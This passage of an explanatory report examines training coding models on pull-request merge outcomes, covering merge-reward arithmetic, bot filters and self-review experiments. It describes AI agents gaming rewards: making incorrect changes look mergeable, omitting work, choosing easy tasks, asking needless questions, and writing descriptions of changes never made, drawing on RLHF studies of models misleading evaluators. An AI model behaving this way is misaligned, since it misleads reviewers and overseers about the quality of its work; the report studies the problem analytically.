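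The Qwen Team used conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually just move on to the next task.

Training then treated the assistant's work before each reply as one unit. For a unit S, the training program calculates

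r(S) = log P_new(S) − log P_old(S),

which is positive if the new model is more likely than the original to produce S. It adjusts the weights to raise r for work that users approved and lower it for work they criticised, and the model imitates the neutral work. This gave 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for imitating all the conversations equally. On one of the company's internal benchmarks, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

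Removing the criticised work lowered the model's average score across three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving that work 80% of the normal weight raised the average to 44.4%. Work that a user criticises can still contain many useful steps, and the same may be true of the unmerged pull requests that Zhu and colleagues discarded.

### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI has described only in general terms how its training relates to pull requests. OpenAI (2025), a system card addendum published on 16 May 2025, states that the company trained codex-1, the first model behind Codex, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The aim was to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", follows instructions and passes tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* repeats this description.

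The statement describes the behaviour OpenAI wanted but not the source of the reward, which could have been ratings from programmers, a grading model, merged pull requests or a mixture. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's summary of a conversation with the developers, adds that the model had to learn to write proper descriptions, match a project's style, create thorough tests and produce "mergeable code". The summary doesn't mention merge outcomes either.

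This training may have contributed to Codex's high merge rate in 2025, but the public data can't separate its effect from that of operators' screening.

No public research paper appears to describe training a model by having it open pull requests on GitHub and rewarding it when people merged them. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on merges, and Cursor rewarded a deployed model based on users' responses in its editor, but neither rewarded a deployed model for merges. A company could train a model this way without publishing it.

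### Why merges are harder to use than edits in an editor

A reward based directly on merges would arrive much later than Cursor's, because Composer usually receives a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Devin's median times are 2.2 hours for a merge and 93.9 hours for a refusal. With a five-hour training cycle, Cursor could replace the model 18 times before the median refusal arrived. Each cycle would be long enough to receive more than half of the eventual merges but fewer than half of the refusals, so the model would learn from a sample that made its work look better than it was.

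Merges are also rare relative to the amount of work an agent does, because it may complete many requests for every pull request and some of its work never reaches GitHub. Wang and colleagues had access to the agent's own records, but only 9,750 of the 151,837 segments in their data had a merge label. By contrast, a code editor can record the user's response to nearly every suggestion.

A single merge also covers work by several people and agents. A pull request may combine several conversations, and its operator may revert the agent's code or add corrections before the merge. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more detailed label, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged change:

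survival = lines in the final merged change ÷ lines the segment wrote.

Suppose an agent writes 40 lines that the operator deletes, then 30 lines of which 15 remain, then 20 lines that all remain. If the pull request is merged, a merge label gives all three segments a 1. Their survival scores, the fraction of lines in each segment that remain at the merge, are 0, 0.5 and 1. These scores don't include changes after the merge, which the studies of merged code tracked for months.

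Survival labels were even rarer, covering 4% of segments, but they produced a critic with an AUC of 0.69. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.58 for a critic trained on merge labels with the same 24 features, though their best merge critic reached 0.64. Each critic predicted its own kind of label, so part of the difference may be because survival is easier to predict. Another model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified after it was trained to imitate only segments whose code had survived completely. It had solved 46.6% before this training, and it solved 46.2% when trained on random segments instead.

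The difference between editor feedback and merges may shrink as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on such agents at most every few hours. Cursor would then receive fewer responses, but each would be about a finished piece of work, as a merge decision is.

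## Would rewarding merges favour changes that look right over changes that are right?

If a developer set the reward to 1 for a merge and 0 for a refusal, a coding model could raise its average reward either by writing more correct changes or by writing incorrect changes that people are more likely to merge. Both kinds of merge would earn the same reward, so what the model learned would depend on how much each approach raised the average and how easily the model could do it.

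### The arithmetic of a merge reward

Suppose every change is either correct or incorrect. Let q be the share of a model's changes that are correct, m₁ the chance that people merge a correct change, and m₀ the chance that they merge an incorrect one. The average reward is

R = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀.

Raising q adds m₁ − m₀ to the merge rate per unit. The m₀ is subtracted because people would have merged some of the incorrect changes anyway. Raising m₀ adds 1 − q per unit. The table applies the formula to two models, using invented numbers.

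| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that are correct (q) | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of merging a correct change (m₁) | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of merging an incorrect change (m₀) | 50% | 75% |
| Average reward (R) | 0.68 | 0.825 |
| Incorrect share of merged changes | 29% | 45% |

Model B gets the higher reward although its changes are correct less often and nearly half of those merged are wrong. Being correct less often barely lowers its reward, which would rise only to 0.84 if 60% of its changes were correct, as A's are.

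For every 100 changes from Model A, making ten more of them correct would add three merges. Making people ten percentage points more likely to merge its incorrect changes would add four. Better presentation that made people ten points more likely to merge any change, correct or not, would add ten.

The reward still favours correctness as long as m₁ is higher than m₀. In the training method described earlier, the program compares each reward with the average. Model A's correct changes would score 0.12 above its average and its incorrect ones 0.18 below, so training would tend to make correct changes more common, though something else might raise the reward faster.

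The formula can't show whether real training would produce a model like B. People do merge faulty changes, as the re-run performance fixes showed. But the argument also depends on a model being able to get more of its faulty changes merged, and on this being easier than writing correct code. The evidence for both assumptions is indirect. No public study appears to have measured m₁ and m₀ for agent pull requests, which would require checking random samples of merged and refused changes by the same standard.

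### Merges that nobody reviews

Merges without review bring m₁ and m₀ closer together. Suppose nobody checks a share s of pull requests, and people merge these equally often whether or not they are correct. If reviewers merge a correct change with chance r₁ and an incorrect one with chance r₀, then

m₁ − m₀ = (1 − s)(r₁ − r₀).

For example, say reviewers merge 80% of correct changes and 30% of incorrect ones, a gap of 50 points. If people merge 95% of the pull requests they don't check, and those make up 60% of the total, the merge rate rises to 89% for correct changes (m₁) and 69% for incorrect ones (m₀). The gap falls to 20 points. A developer would then need about five times as many outcomes to distinguish correct changes from incorrect ones with the same confidence.

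The 60% in this example is invented, but Duma and colleagues found that most agent pull requests had no recorded review. Some operators had probably checked the changes beforehand, though.

If people merged every change without reviewing it, every attempt would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from it, including how to make changes look right. A quick review is riskier because someone who reads the description and skims the code may respond to how a change looks but miss most of its faults. A model could then raise m₀ through presentation alone.

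Qi and colleagues found some evidence that the content of a change matters most where maintainers decide case by case. In repositories that had merged between 40% and 91% of earlier agent pull requests, deletions made up a clearly larger share of the changed lines in merged performance fixes than in rejected ones. They detected no relationship in repositories that had merged 40% or less, and the estimate was unstable in those that had merged more than 91%.

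### What merged fixes have in common

The same study compared merged and rejected fixes on many features, using 1,105 closed pull requests from 2025. The agents write in different styles and have different merge rates, so the last column shows whether each difference remains after accounting for which agent wrote the fix.

| Feature | Merged | Rejected | Difference after accounting for the agent |
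|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted lines as a share of changed lines | 0.26 | 0.15 | Yes, for Copilot, Codex and Devin |
| Median lines changed | 90 | 159 | Within Copilot only |
| Median words in the description | 97 | 271 | None found |
| Numerical claim in the description | 28% | 35% | None found |
| Measurement attached | 15% | 20% | None found |
| Test file changed | 35% | 37% | None found |

The deleted-line share is

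d = lines deleted ÷ (lines deleted + lines added).

Deleted lines make up about half of the changed lines in a fix that rewrites existing code, and none in a fix that only adds code. In 50 of the 74 repositories with both merged and rejected fixes, the merged fixes had the higher share of deleted lines. In a regression that also included the agent, the description and the repository's history, each ten-point increase in that share multiplied the odds of a merge by about 1.3.

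Two Codex fixes of similar size illustrate the difference. In protoactor-dotnet, the program kept recreating random-number generators, and Codex replaced them with a single shared one. The fix added 32 lines and deleted 30, and the operator merged it after eight minutes. In nuxtcommerce, Codex added caching rules, a new file and a wrapper around existing code, adding 48 lines and deleting 9 in total. The owner closed that fix without comment after four days.

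Deleting code may help a fix get merged because it leaves less to read and maintain. Qi and colleagues tested what a reader could notice by giving Claude Opus 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and repository. Without being told the outcomes, Opus chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. Choosing the fix with the higher share of deleted lines would have picked the merged one in only 24 pairs, and choosing the smaller fix would have done so in 23.

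Opus's most common criticism was that a fix added components, such as new caches and helper modules. It rated the rejected fix as adding more of them in 25 pairs, and the merged fix in nine. Some of these public pull requests may have been in Opus's training data, and some merged fixes may have been improved during review. Even so, the result suggests that maintainers' decisions partly reflect real differences in the code.

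Counting deleted lines would be a poor substitute for judging those differences. If a fix adds 40 lines and deletes 10, deletions make up a 0.20 share of the changed lines. If the model also reformats 30 unrelated lines, the fix adds 70 and deletes 40, and the share rises to 0.36 although the code is no simpler.

### Smaller patches and easier tasks

Nachuma and Zibran also found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, after controlling for the agent and whether anyone had reviewed the change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends giving agents narrow tasks for this reason. But a large patch often comes from a difficult task, so making it smaller wouldn't necessarily improve its chances.

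The kind of project matters too. In programming-language, big-data and build-tool projects, people merged 37% of the performance fixes that coordinated changes across several files and 56% of the others. In content, library and server-client projects, the rates were 70% and 67%. So a preference for small patches isn't universal, at least for performance fixes.

A model could learn to write smaller patches by finding simpler solutions, which would be a real improvement. It could also learn to leave work out, for example by fixing a bug in one function but not the same bug in a similar one. Both kinds of patch would earn the same merge reward unless the person merging them noticed the omission.

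Choosing easier tasks can also raise the merge rate. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports merge rates by agent and task in the AIDev subset. People merged 63% of Copilot's changes to continuous integration and 27% of its performance improvements. Codex's lowest rate was also for performance, at 68%.

An agent's operator usually chooses its task. But an agent that searches a repository for improvements could learn to propose only safe ones. An agent with an assigned task could do only the easy part, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits.

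Training can reduce this incentive by comparing several attempts at the same task, because an easy task then raises the average as well as each individual reward. But on GitHub, a task usually produces only one pull request. A developer who compared rewards across tasks would have to adjust for difficulty, because otherwise the model would get credit for easy work.

### Persuasive descriptions and reassuring tests

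When Codex, Copilot and Devin were each examined separately, the length of a pull request's description, its promotional wording and its numerical claims made no detectable difference to whether it was merged. Pull requests with short, plain descriptions were merged more often in the pooled figures because of the mix of agents. Codex typically wrote about 40 words and had a high merge rate, while Copilot and Devin wrote 250 to 400 and had lower ones.

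The quality of commit messages is similarly unconnected to merge rates. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran used a classifier that rates a message as good if it explains both what changed and why. Averaged across task types, 32% of Codex's messages met this standard, compared with 68% of Claude Code's. Codex still had the highest merge rates for most tasks. The people who run Codex often merge its work themselves, so they may have had little need for an explanation.

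Adding tests didn't seem to make merging more likely either. People merged 51% of closed performance fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark, 54% of those with only functional tests and 58% of those with no changed tests. Nachuma and Zibran likewise found no independent association between adding tests and merging. If that reflects how people decide, a merge reward would do little to encourage a model to write tests, let alone good ones, and the model might learn to skip them.

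The effect of these correlations on training would depend on where the reward came from. If people decided whether to merge each of the model's pull requests, a shorter description would raise the reward only if it changed their decisions. If the reward came from a model that predicts merges, the correlation alone would be enough to raise it. A predictor trained on pull requests from several agents could learn to score short descriptions higher because Codex writes them. The coding model would then shorten its descriptions even if no maintainer cared about their length.

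### Descriptions that don't match the code

A description can also claim something the code doesn't do. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for this in 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev subset, using data up to August 2025. They calculated a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

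The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks, for example, whether a pull request whose description mentions tests also changes test files. The task-type part compares the description's wording with the pull request's label. Gong and colleagues treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

They found 406 serious mismatches, or 1.7% of the total. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, about a quarter of those the score had flagged were false alarms, and the score had missed 45% of the real mismatches. The researchers also sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type. The most common, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that nobody had made.

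People merged 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 and had only eight of them merged. Many of these may be drafts of failed attempts whose descriptions nobody updated. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

Excluding Copilot, people merged 107 of the 172 mismatched pull requests from the other four agents (about 62%), compared with about 82% of the rest. Mismatch was still associated with a lower merge rate after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change. People therefore seem to reject some pull requests because their descriptions are misleading, but they still merge most of them.

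The score detects only obvious mismatches. A description that names the right files but claims the wrong effect could pass, as the one for wavesurfer.js probably would. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their changes, but it measures this by text similarity, which can't show whether the code works as described. A merge reward would discourage the false claims that people notice, and a model could respond by making accurate claims or false ones that are harder to check.

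### Redundant code and friendly comments

Redundant code is a less visible problem, because a function that duplicates an existing one can work perfectly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured it in 617 pull requests to crewAI. They used a language model to convert each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pull request, they compared every new function f with every existing function g and kept the highest similarity:

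redundancy = max cos(v(f), v(g)).

The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The researchers excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed. They also classified the emotions in review comments on a broader set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

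Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers can miss redundancy when code looks plausible. They suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to write code that looks correct and helpful. They didn't test either explanation. They didn't compare the comments on redundant pull requests with those on other pull requests, or check whether redundancy affected merging. People may also be polite to a bot while rejecting its code. crewAI's AI-written reviews came from a maintainer's account, so the study may have counted some of them as human comments.

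Some reviewers do compare a change with the existing code around it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the repository outside the proposed change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. Not all of these comments are complaints about duplication.

In GitButler, an application for managing code changes, Copilot added a new service to store users' names and emails so that the program wouldn't keep looking them up. The fix changed 188 lines of product code, only 13 of them deletions. Its test confirmed that asking for a name twice caused only one lookup. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the program already had a caching system. The test was correct but couldn't show that the new service was unnecessary.

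### Experiments on training from human approval

No public experiment has trained a model on merges and then checked whether its code became more correct. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on ratings from people or from a program that imitates their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at their tasks or only better at convincing people.

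For their programming experiment, the researchers first observed how people checked code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They imitated this by rewarding a small coding model, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests for the problem, which averaged 34.

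Ten students then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they became 18.3 percentage points more likely to approve an incorrect program. These results correspond to a rise in m₀ with almost no change in q.

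The trained model made fewer of the common errors that people look for, but its programs were less readable. Some passed every test that the students wrote but failed the full set of tests. A merge reward could have a similar effect if maintainers relied on a few simple checks.

Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when a model answered questions about long stories. With one reward model, evaluators approved 41.0% of incorrect answers before training and 65.1% after. These question-answering results have since been challenged.

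In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments. The training program cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have determined the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

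They then switched to a newer model, provided the full stories and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward increased. The original result therefore depended heavily on the setup.

The critique leaves the programming result less certain but doesn't overturn it. Chandna and colleagues found that the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat that training or any of the tests with people, and they retrained the question-answering model with only one of its two reward models.

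The original question-answering model couldn't raise q because it lacked the information to answer correctly, so it could increase its reward only by making its answers more convincing. Once it had the full story, it did raise q. What a model learns therefore depends on how easily it can improve each quantity, as well as on how much each improvement adds to the reward.

A coding agent is closer to the corrected setup in one respect, because it can read the repository and run the code. But a person who merges a change after reading only its description resembles the uninformed reward model. Training on merges could therefore mean that people who often can't recognise the right answer are judging a model that can find it.

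Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern. They write that production systems have learned to mislead people when companies optimised for feedback from users, which they distinguish from ratings by paid evaluators. Merges are closer to feedback from users, since the person deciding whether to merge usually wants a finished change rather than an accurate evaluation of the model.

### What maintainers catch

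Maintainers who discuss a change often have good reasons for refusing it. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 agent pull requests, half merged and half not. They concluded that ten of the 30 unmerged requests failed because of disagreements about design, seven because of incomplete solutions and two because of incorrect code or failing checks. In all 30 merged requests, reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent revised its work in response. They chose part of the sample by judgement, so these shares don't apply to agent pull requests in general.

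A refusal can also be more accurate than a test or a measurement. In a project called Thoth, Copilot delayed loading a large library until the first INIT command. According to the pull request, this cut initial loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to load the library. The pull request closed after 2.2 hours. A reward based only on initial loading time would have counted the change as a success.

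The features linked to merging may also reflect real quality. Small patches are easier to check, and replacing code usually leaves less to maintain than adding a new mechanism. A model that learned these habits from merges could become more useful even if its code passed no more tests than before.

Longer descriptions, promotional wording and numerical claims are easy ways to make a pull request more persuasive, but in the 2025 data they had no detectable effect on merge rates for any of the three main agents. This is some evidence that maintainers aren't easy to impress. But the data cover only the ways those agents' pull requests happened to vary, and a model trained on millions of merge decisions could discover methods of persuasion that these studies didn't measure.

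The studies show that people merge some faulty changes and often leave no written review. The claim that a model would learn to exploit this is still an inference, supported by a disputed experiment and by Composer's behaviour under a different reward. Qi and colleagues propose directly testing one missing step. With maintainers' consent, researchers would submit the same performance improvement to the same repositories in two forms, one that mostly replaces code and one that mostly adds it. If both forms worked equally well but people merged one more often, the difference in merge rates would show how much a model could gain by changing only the form of its code.

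## What happens when merged agent code becomes training data?

Merge decisions can affect a coding model even if no model developer uses them as a reward. Model developers train on public code and usually treat merged code as good code. Agents now write some of that code, so a later model may learn from an earlier model's work as if it were accepted human practice.

### The retraining loop

The Codex fix to wavesurfer.js, for example, includes a cache that never fills. When the library's owner merged it, the faulty lines became part of a public repository. If a company copies that repository for a training set, it may train a model on the finished file, which has no record of who wrote each line. The company may also collect the pull request as a worked example of a problem and its solution. A filter that keeps only merged changes would not remove it. Training on the fix makes the next model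 slightly more likely to write similar code, which people may also merge.

One faulty cache among millions of changes would make no noticeable difference to a model trained on them. Training on merged agent code does harm only if agents often make the same kinds of mistake and people merge them. It can also pass on good coding practices, because a later model learns from agents' correct changes too.

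Good evidence supports most of the steps. Agents open very many pull requests, and people merge most of them. Merged code also reaches training sets. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects that fixed them through merged pull requests, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its material has appeared in models' training data. But no public study appears to have measured whether agents' merged code has made any released model better or worse.

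### Why bot filters miss agents

Published training pipelines remove pull requests from bots, but their filters suit older bots that update software libraries. Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model on two million pull requests, rejected those from accounts whose usernames begin or end with "bot" or contain terms such as "dependabot", "renovate" or "auto". They also rejected pull requests with words such as "bump" or "dependency" in the title. Their list doesn't name any coding agent. If their program applied the patterns exactly as printed, even Devin's account would pass, because its name, `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, ends in a bracket.

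For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built a second dataset using the method behind StarCoder2, an older open code model. That method also identifies bots by usernames and keywords, and drops pull requests on which only bots commented. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a third pipeline, which keeps merged pull requests and excludes those created by bots. In its Python collection, six million of 13 million pull requests passed these and related filters. A pull request written by Codex but opened from its operator's account could pass all three pipelines.

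How much agent code these datasets contain depends on when their pull requests were opened. Meta's SWE-RL used GitHub activity only up to August 2024, before agents were opening pull requests in large numbers. Newer collections can include many agent-written pull requests.

A stricter filter could search for the marks that agents leave, but someone would have to keep the list of marks up to date. Popescu and colleagues used branch names, accounts and stock phrases from at least 11 products to separate agent pull requests from human ones. Even a research sample can contain many mislabeled pull requests. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests, about one in six, from AIDev's human sample because bots or AI agents had created them, leaving 5,574. They searched for bot-like usernames and product names, then checked the product-name matches by hand, which would be impractical for millions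 of pull requests.

Barrak and colleagues found traces of an agent in 12.3% of seemingly human infrastructure pull requests, and they report that this share grew between January 2025 and May 2026.

Keeping only merged pull requests would have raised the agents' share slightly, because their overall merge rate was higher than people's. Of every 1,000 pull requests that appeared human, about 108 were merged agent pull requests and 692 were merged human ones, so agents accounted for 13.4% of the merged total.

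Undisclosed agents' share of the text could be much larger, because agent pull requests were about four times the size of human ones. If that ratio held for the average merged change, undisclosed agents would have supplied about 38% of the changed lines. Most pipelines limit length, which would reduce that share.

Model developers could check commits for traces of agents, as Barrak and colleagues did, and remove the code that has them, but nobody knows how much agent code has no trace. Developers could also avoid nearly all agent pull requests by training only on older code, but the model couldn't learn about newer libraries from that code.

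### Which projects and tasks supply the data

Most merged agent code comes from projects that welcome agents, because they receive more agent pull requests and merge a larger share of them. Merged code is therefore not a representative sample of what agents write or of what maintainers would accept.

Suppose 100 projects receive agent pull requests. Ten welcome them, receive 300 each and merge 90%. The other 90 receive 20 each and merge 40%. The first ten projects receive 3,000 of the 4,800 pull requests (63%) and supply 2,700 of the 3,420 merges (79%). A model trained on these merges would mostly learn what those ten projects accept.

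Capping the number of merged pull requests from each project would help if the cap were low enough. With a cap of 50, the ten projects would supply 500 of 1,220 pull requests, or 41%. The cap of 2,000 that Zhu and colleagues used would remove no pull requests.

These numbers are invented, but real activity is also concentrated. Barrak and colleagues found that the busiest 1% of repositories accounted for 19% to 36% of each group of pull requests they studied, including those written by people. In the AIDev subset of popular repositories, Devin's pull requests came from 288 repositories, while a similar number from Copilot came from 1,012, according to *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026). One user can also produce a lot of data. Popescu and colleagues cite a developer who submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, after submitting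 176 without agents in three years.

The choice of tasks narrows the sample further. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which writes the change and opens the pull request. Maintainers presumably choose issues they expect Copilot to handle. Devin can also explore a codebase and select tasks itself. Merging also favours easier work, since people merge agents' documentation changes more often than their features. Agent code in a training set would therefore contain few examples of the difficult problems people kept for themselves, although human pull requests may still cover them.

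If a project accepts pull requests only from collaborators, its files stay public and a model can still learn from them. But GitHub no longer records which outside changes its maintainers would have refused, so a dataset of merged and rejected changes lacks those refusals. The StarCoder2 method also excludes code from users who ask to keep it out of training data. Maintainers who object most strongly to AI are probably the most likely to opt out, which would leave fewer examples of what they accept. This is conjecture, because no study here compares the standards of projects that opted out with those of projects that stayed.

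### How review standards can change

Even the projects that remain may change their standards from year to year. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review patches from SWE-bench. It lists as one of the study's limitations that open source standards could shift substantially as agents write and review more code, but it didn't measure any such shift.

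The standard could change through existing code, because maintainers often want a new change to match the code around it, and agents now write some of that code. In crewAI, for example, agents' new functions resembled existing ones more closely than people's did. If maintainers merge several near-duplicates, another one may seem normal for the project. This too is conjecture, since nobody has followed how the same reviewers respond to such code over time.

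AI review could also change what gets merged. In 2025 AIDev data from repositories with at least 500 stars, Peralta and colleagues found that 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests had reviews only from bots. These included 595 of the 6,774 merged pull requests, or about 9%. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 GitHub announcement that put the number of code reviews by Copilot at 60 million.

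Song and colleagues use a formula to show when review stops filtering. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model writes change y for task x, and r(x, y) the probability that a reviewer accepts it. Among accepted changes, y then has the probability

p(y | x) · r(x, y) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for that task. If the reviewer is equally likely to accept everything the model writes, r equals Z and the two cancel out. The accepted changes then have the same mix of good and bad as the unreviewed ones.

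In the earlier reward example, 60% of Model A's changes were correct. People merged correct changes more often than incorrect ones, so 71% of the merged changes were correct. If they had merged both equally often, the share would have stayed at 60%, and review would not have improved the training data.

An AI reviewer could approach this point if it shares the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. Song and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured text similar to their own. But an AI reviewer can run tests or come from a different developer than the agent, and it may catch faults that a hurried operator would miss.

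Merge rates alone can't show whether review standards are getting stricter or looser. The rise in GitHub's merge rate for agents during 2026 could reflect less demanding reviews, better agents or easier tasks. Some projects have become stricter, limiting contributions after receiving many poor ones.

### Experiments with model-written code

Song and colleagues tested a small version of the loop on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The researchers compared three kinds of review:

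- **No review:** The model trained on whatever it wrote.
- **Fixed checks:** One check required the program to compile. Another limited repetition and set a minimum length.
- **Self-review:** The model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the top quarter. One version chose the programs it found most predictable, and the other chose those it rated as good.

The table gives the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises. For fixed checks and self-review, it shows whichever version scored higher on this benchmark after five rounds.

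| Model | At the start | No review | Fixed checks | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below its starting score, whichever filter was used. Song and colleagues conclude, with some evidence, that stable training of this kind needs checks that don't depend on the model. When a model rated its own programs, its ratings rose as its benchmark scores fell. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review would run, compared with 33.4% without review and 89.8% with the compilation check.

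The final scores support the conclusion less clearly. Self-review gave the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models, perhaps because it rejected three-quarters of the programs while the compilation check rejected only about a tenth. On MBPP+, a similar benchmark, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review. None of the main training regimes used human code, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of model-written code from the effect of repeatedly training on a small dataset.

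In a smaller case study, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (*Chasing Shadows*, 2025) also trained a code model repeatedly on its own output. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from one generation to the next.

Model-written code can still be useful training material. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, trained Command 7B on 70,000 programs written mainly by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, together with 70,000 samples of public code. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the tests used to select the programs. When the most demanding tests were used, Command 7B scored seven percentage points higher across several benchmarks than it did without this training, although the public code contributed to that gain.

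Two further comparisons suggest that correctness mattered more than who wrote the code. Training on correct model-written solutions gave scores about three points higher than training on incorrect ones for the same distribution of problems. Scores from training on model-written solutions also came within one point of scores from training on human-written ones.

Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the average score by three points, but requiring three or four lowered it. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate comparison, training on a set with more hard problems gave a score six points higher than training on one with more easy problems, even though the programs in the harder set had to pass only 60% of their tests. If merges also favour easy tasks, a training set of merged agent code could contain too few hard ones, even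 if every change in it is correct.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with OpenHands is closer to what happens on GitHub because it used agents' work on real requests. Their model improved when it imitated only the code that people had kept, but not when it imitated a random selection. But the experiment covered only one round of training.

None of these experiments reproduces the whole loop. On GitHub, agents often test their code before submitting it, and people correct some of it before merging. Training sets also include a lot of older human code. A small model that learns from a stronger agent's merged work is in a similar position to Command 7B. A lab with one of the strongest models has no better model to learn from, so Song and colleagues' experiment may be more relevant to it. However, the models in that experiment had no fresh human code and no reviewer who understood the task.

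## How can merge outcomes be made a better training signal?

A team that wants to train a coding model on merge outcomes can correct for some of the signal's faults. The table lists five corrections in the order a team would apply them.

| Correction | Fault it addresses | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select cases and credit only the agent's work | Decisions that contain no judgement of the code, and reviewers' repairs | Fewer outcomes | Credit for surviving code tested in imitation |
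| Subtract the expected merge rate | Lenient and strict projects | A merge history for each project | Proposed |
| Add tests and measurements | Faults that people merge unnoticed | Working environments and computing time | Tests used widely in training, but not combined with merges |
| Wait for later outcomes | Faults that appear after the merge | Weeks of delay | Proposed |
| Audit a random sample | Merges that rise without correctness | Hundreds of checks per version | Proposed |

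### Choosing the cases

The team first sets aside outcomes that provide little information about the code, such as self-merges without review, automatic closures and unexplained rejections. Peralta and colleagues recommend treating unexplained rejections separately or excluding them.

This selection removes roughly half of the closed performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied. About 203 of the 625 merges were self-merges within an hour, without any text from a person. Of the 480 rejections, about 293 had no stated reason and 37 came from Devin's inactivity rule. That leaves about 422 merges and 150 rejections. The merge rate rises from 57% to 74% because the selection removes more than two-thirds of the rejections but only about a third of the merges.

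Discarding unexplained rejections leaves cases that are clearer but less representative, and some of the discarded rejections were probably of bad code. Instead, the team could count each unexplained rejection as a partial failure. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, agents had caused 53% of the rejections with a visible reason. If the unexplained ones are similar, each could count as 0.53 of a failure.

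The agent should also get credit only for its own commits. Peralta and colleagues describe a reviewer who added corrections to a Copilot pull request in primer/view_components, a library of interface components, and then merged it.

One solution is Wang and colleagues' survival score, the share of an agent's lines that remain in the merged change. But the score doesn't account for omissions, so an agent gets full credit if a reviewer keeps all of its lines but has to add missing tests.

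The team also needs to save each version of a pull request as it arrives, because a force push replaces a branch's existing history, and the remaining commits may not show who wrote what. Nachuma and Zibran found force pushes in some agent pull requests.

### Subtracting the expected merge rate

Projects differ greatly in how readily they merge agents' work. Qi and colleagues found that people merged 33% of performance fixes in the repositories with the lowest earlier merge rates and 84% in those with the highest. To adjust for this, the team subtracts the project's expected merge rate b from the outcome m, which is 1 for a merge and 0 for a rejection:

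A = m − b.

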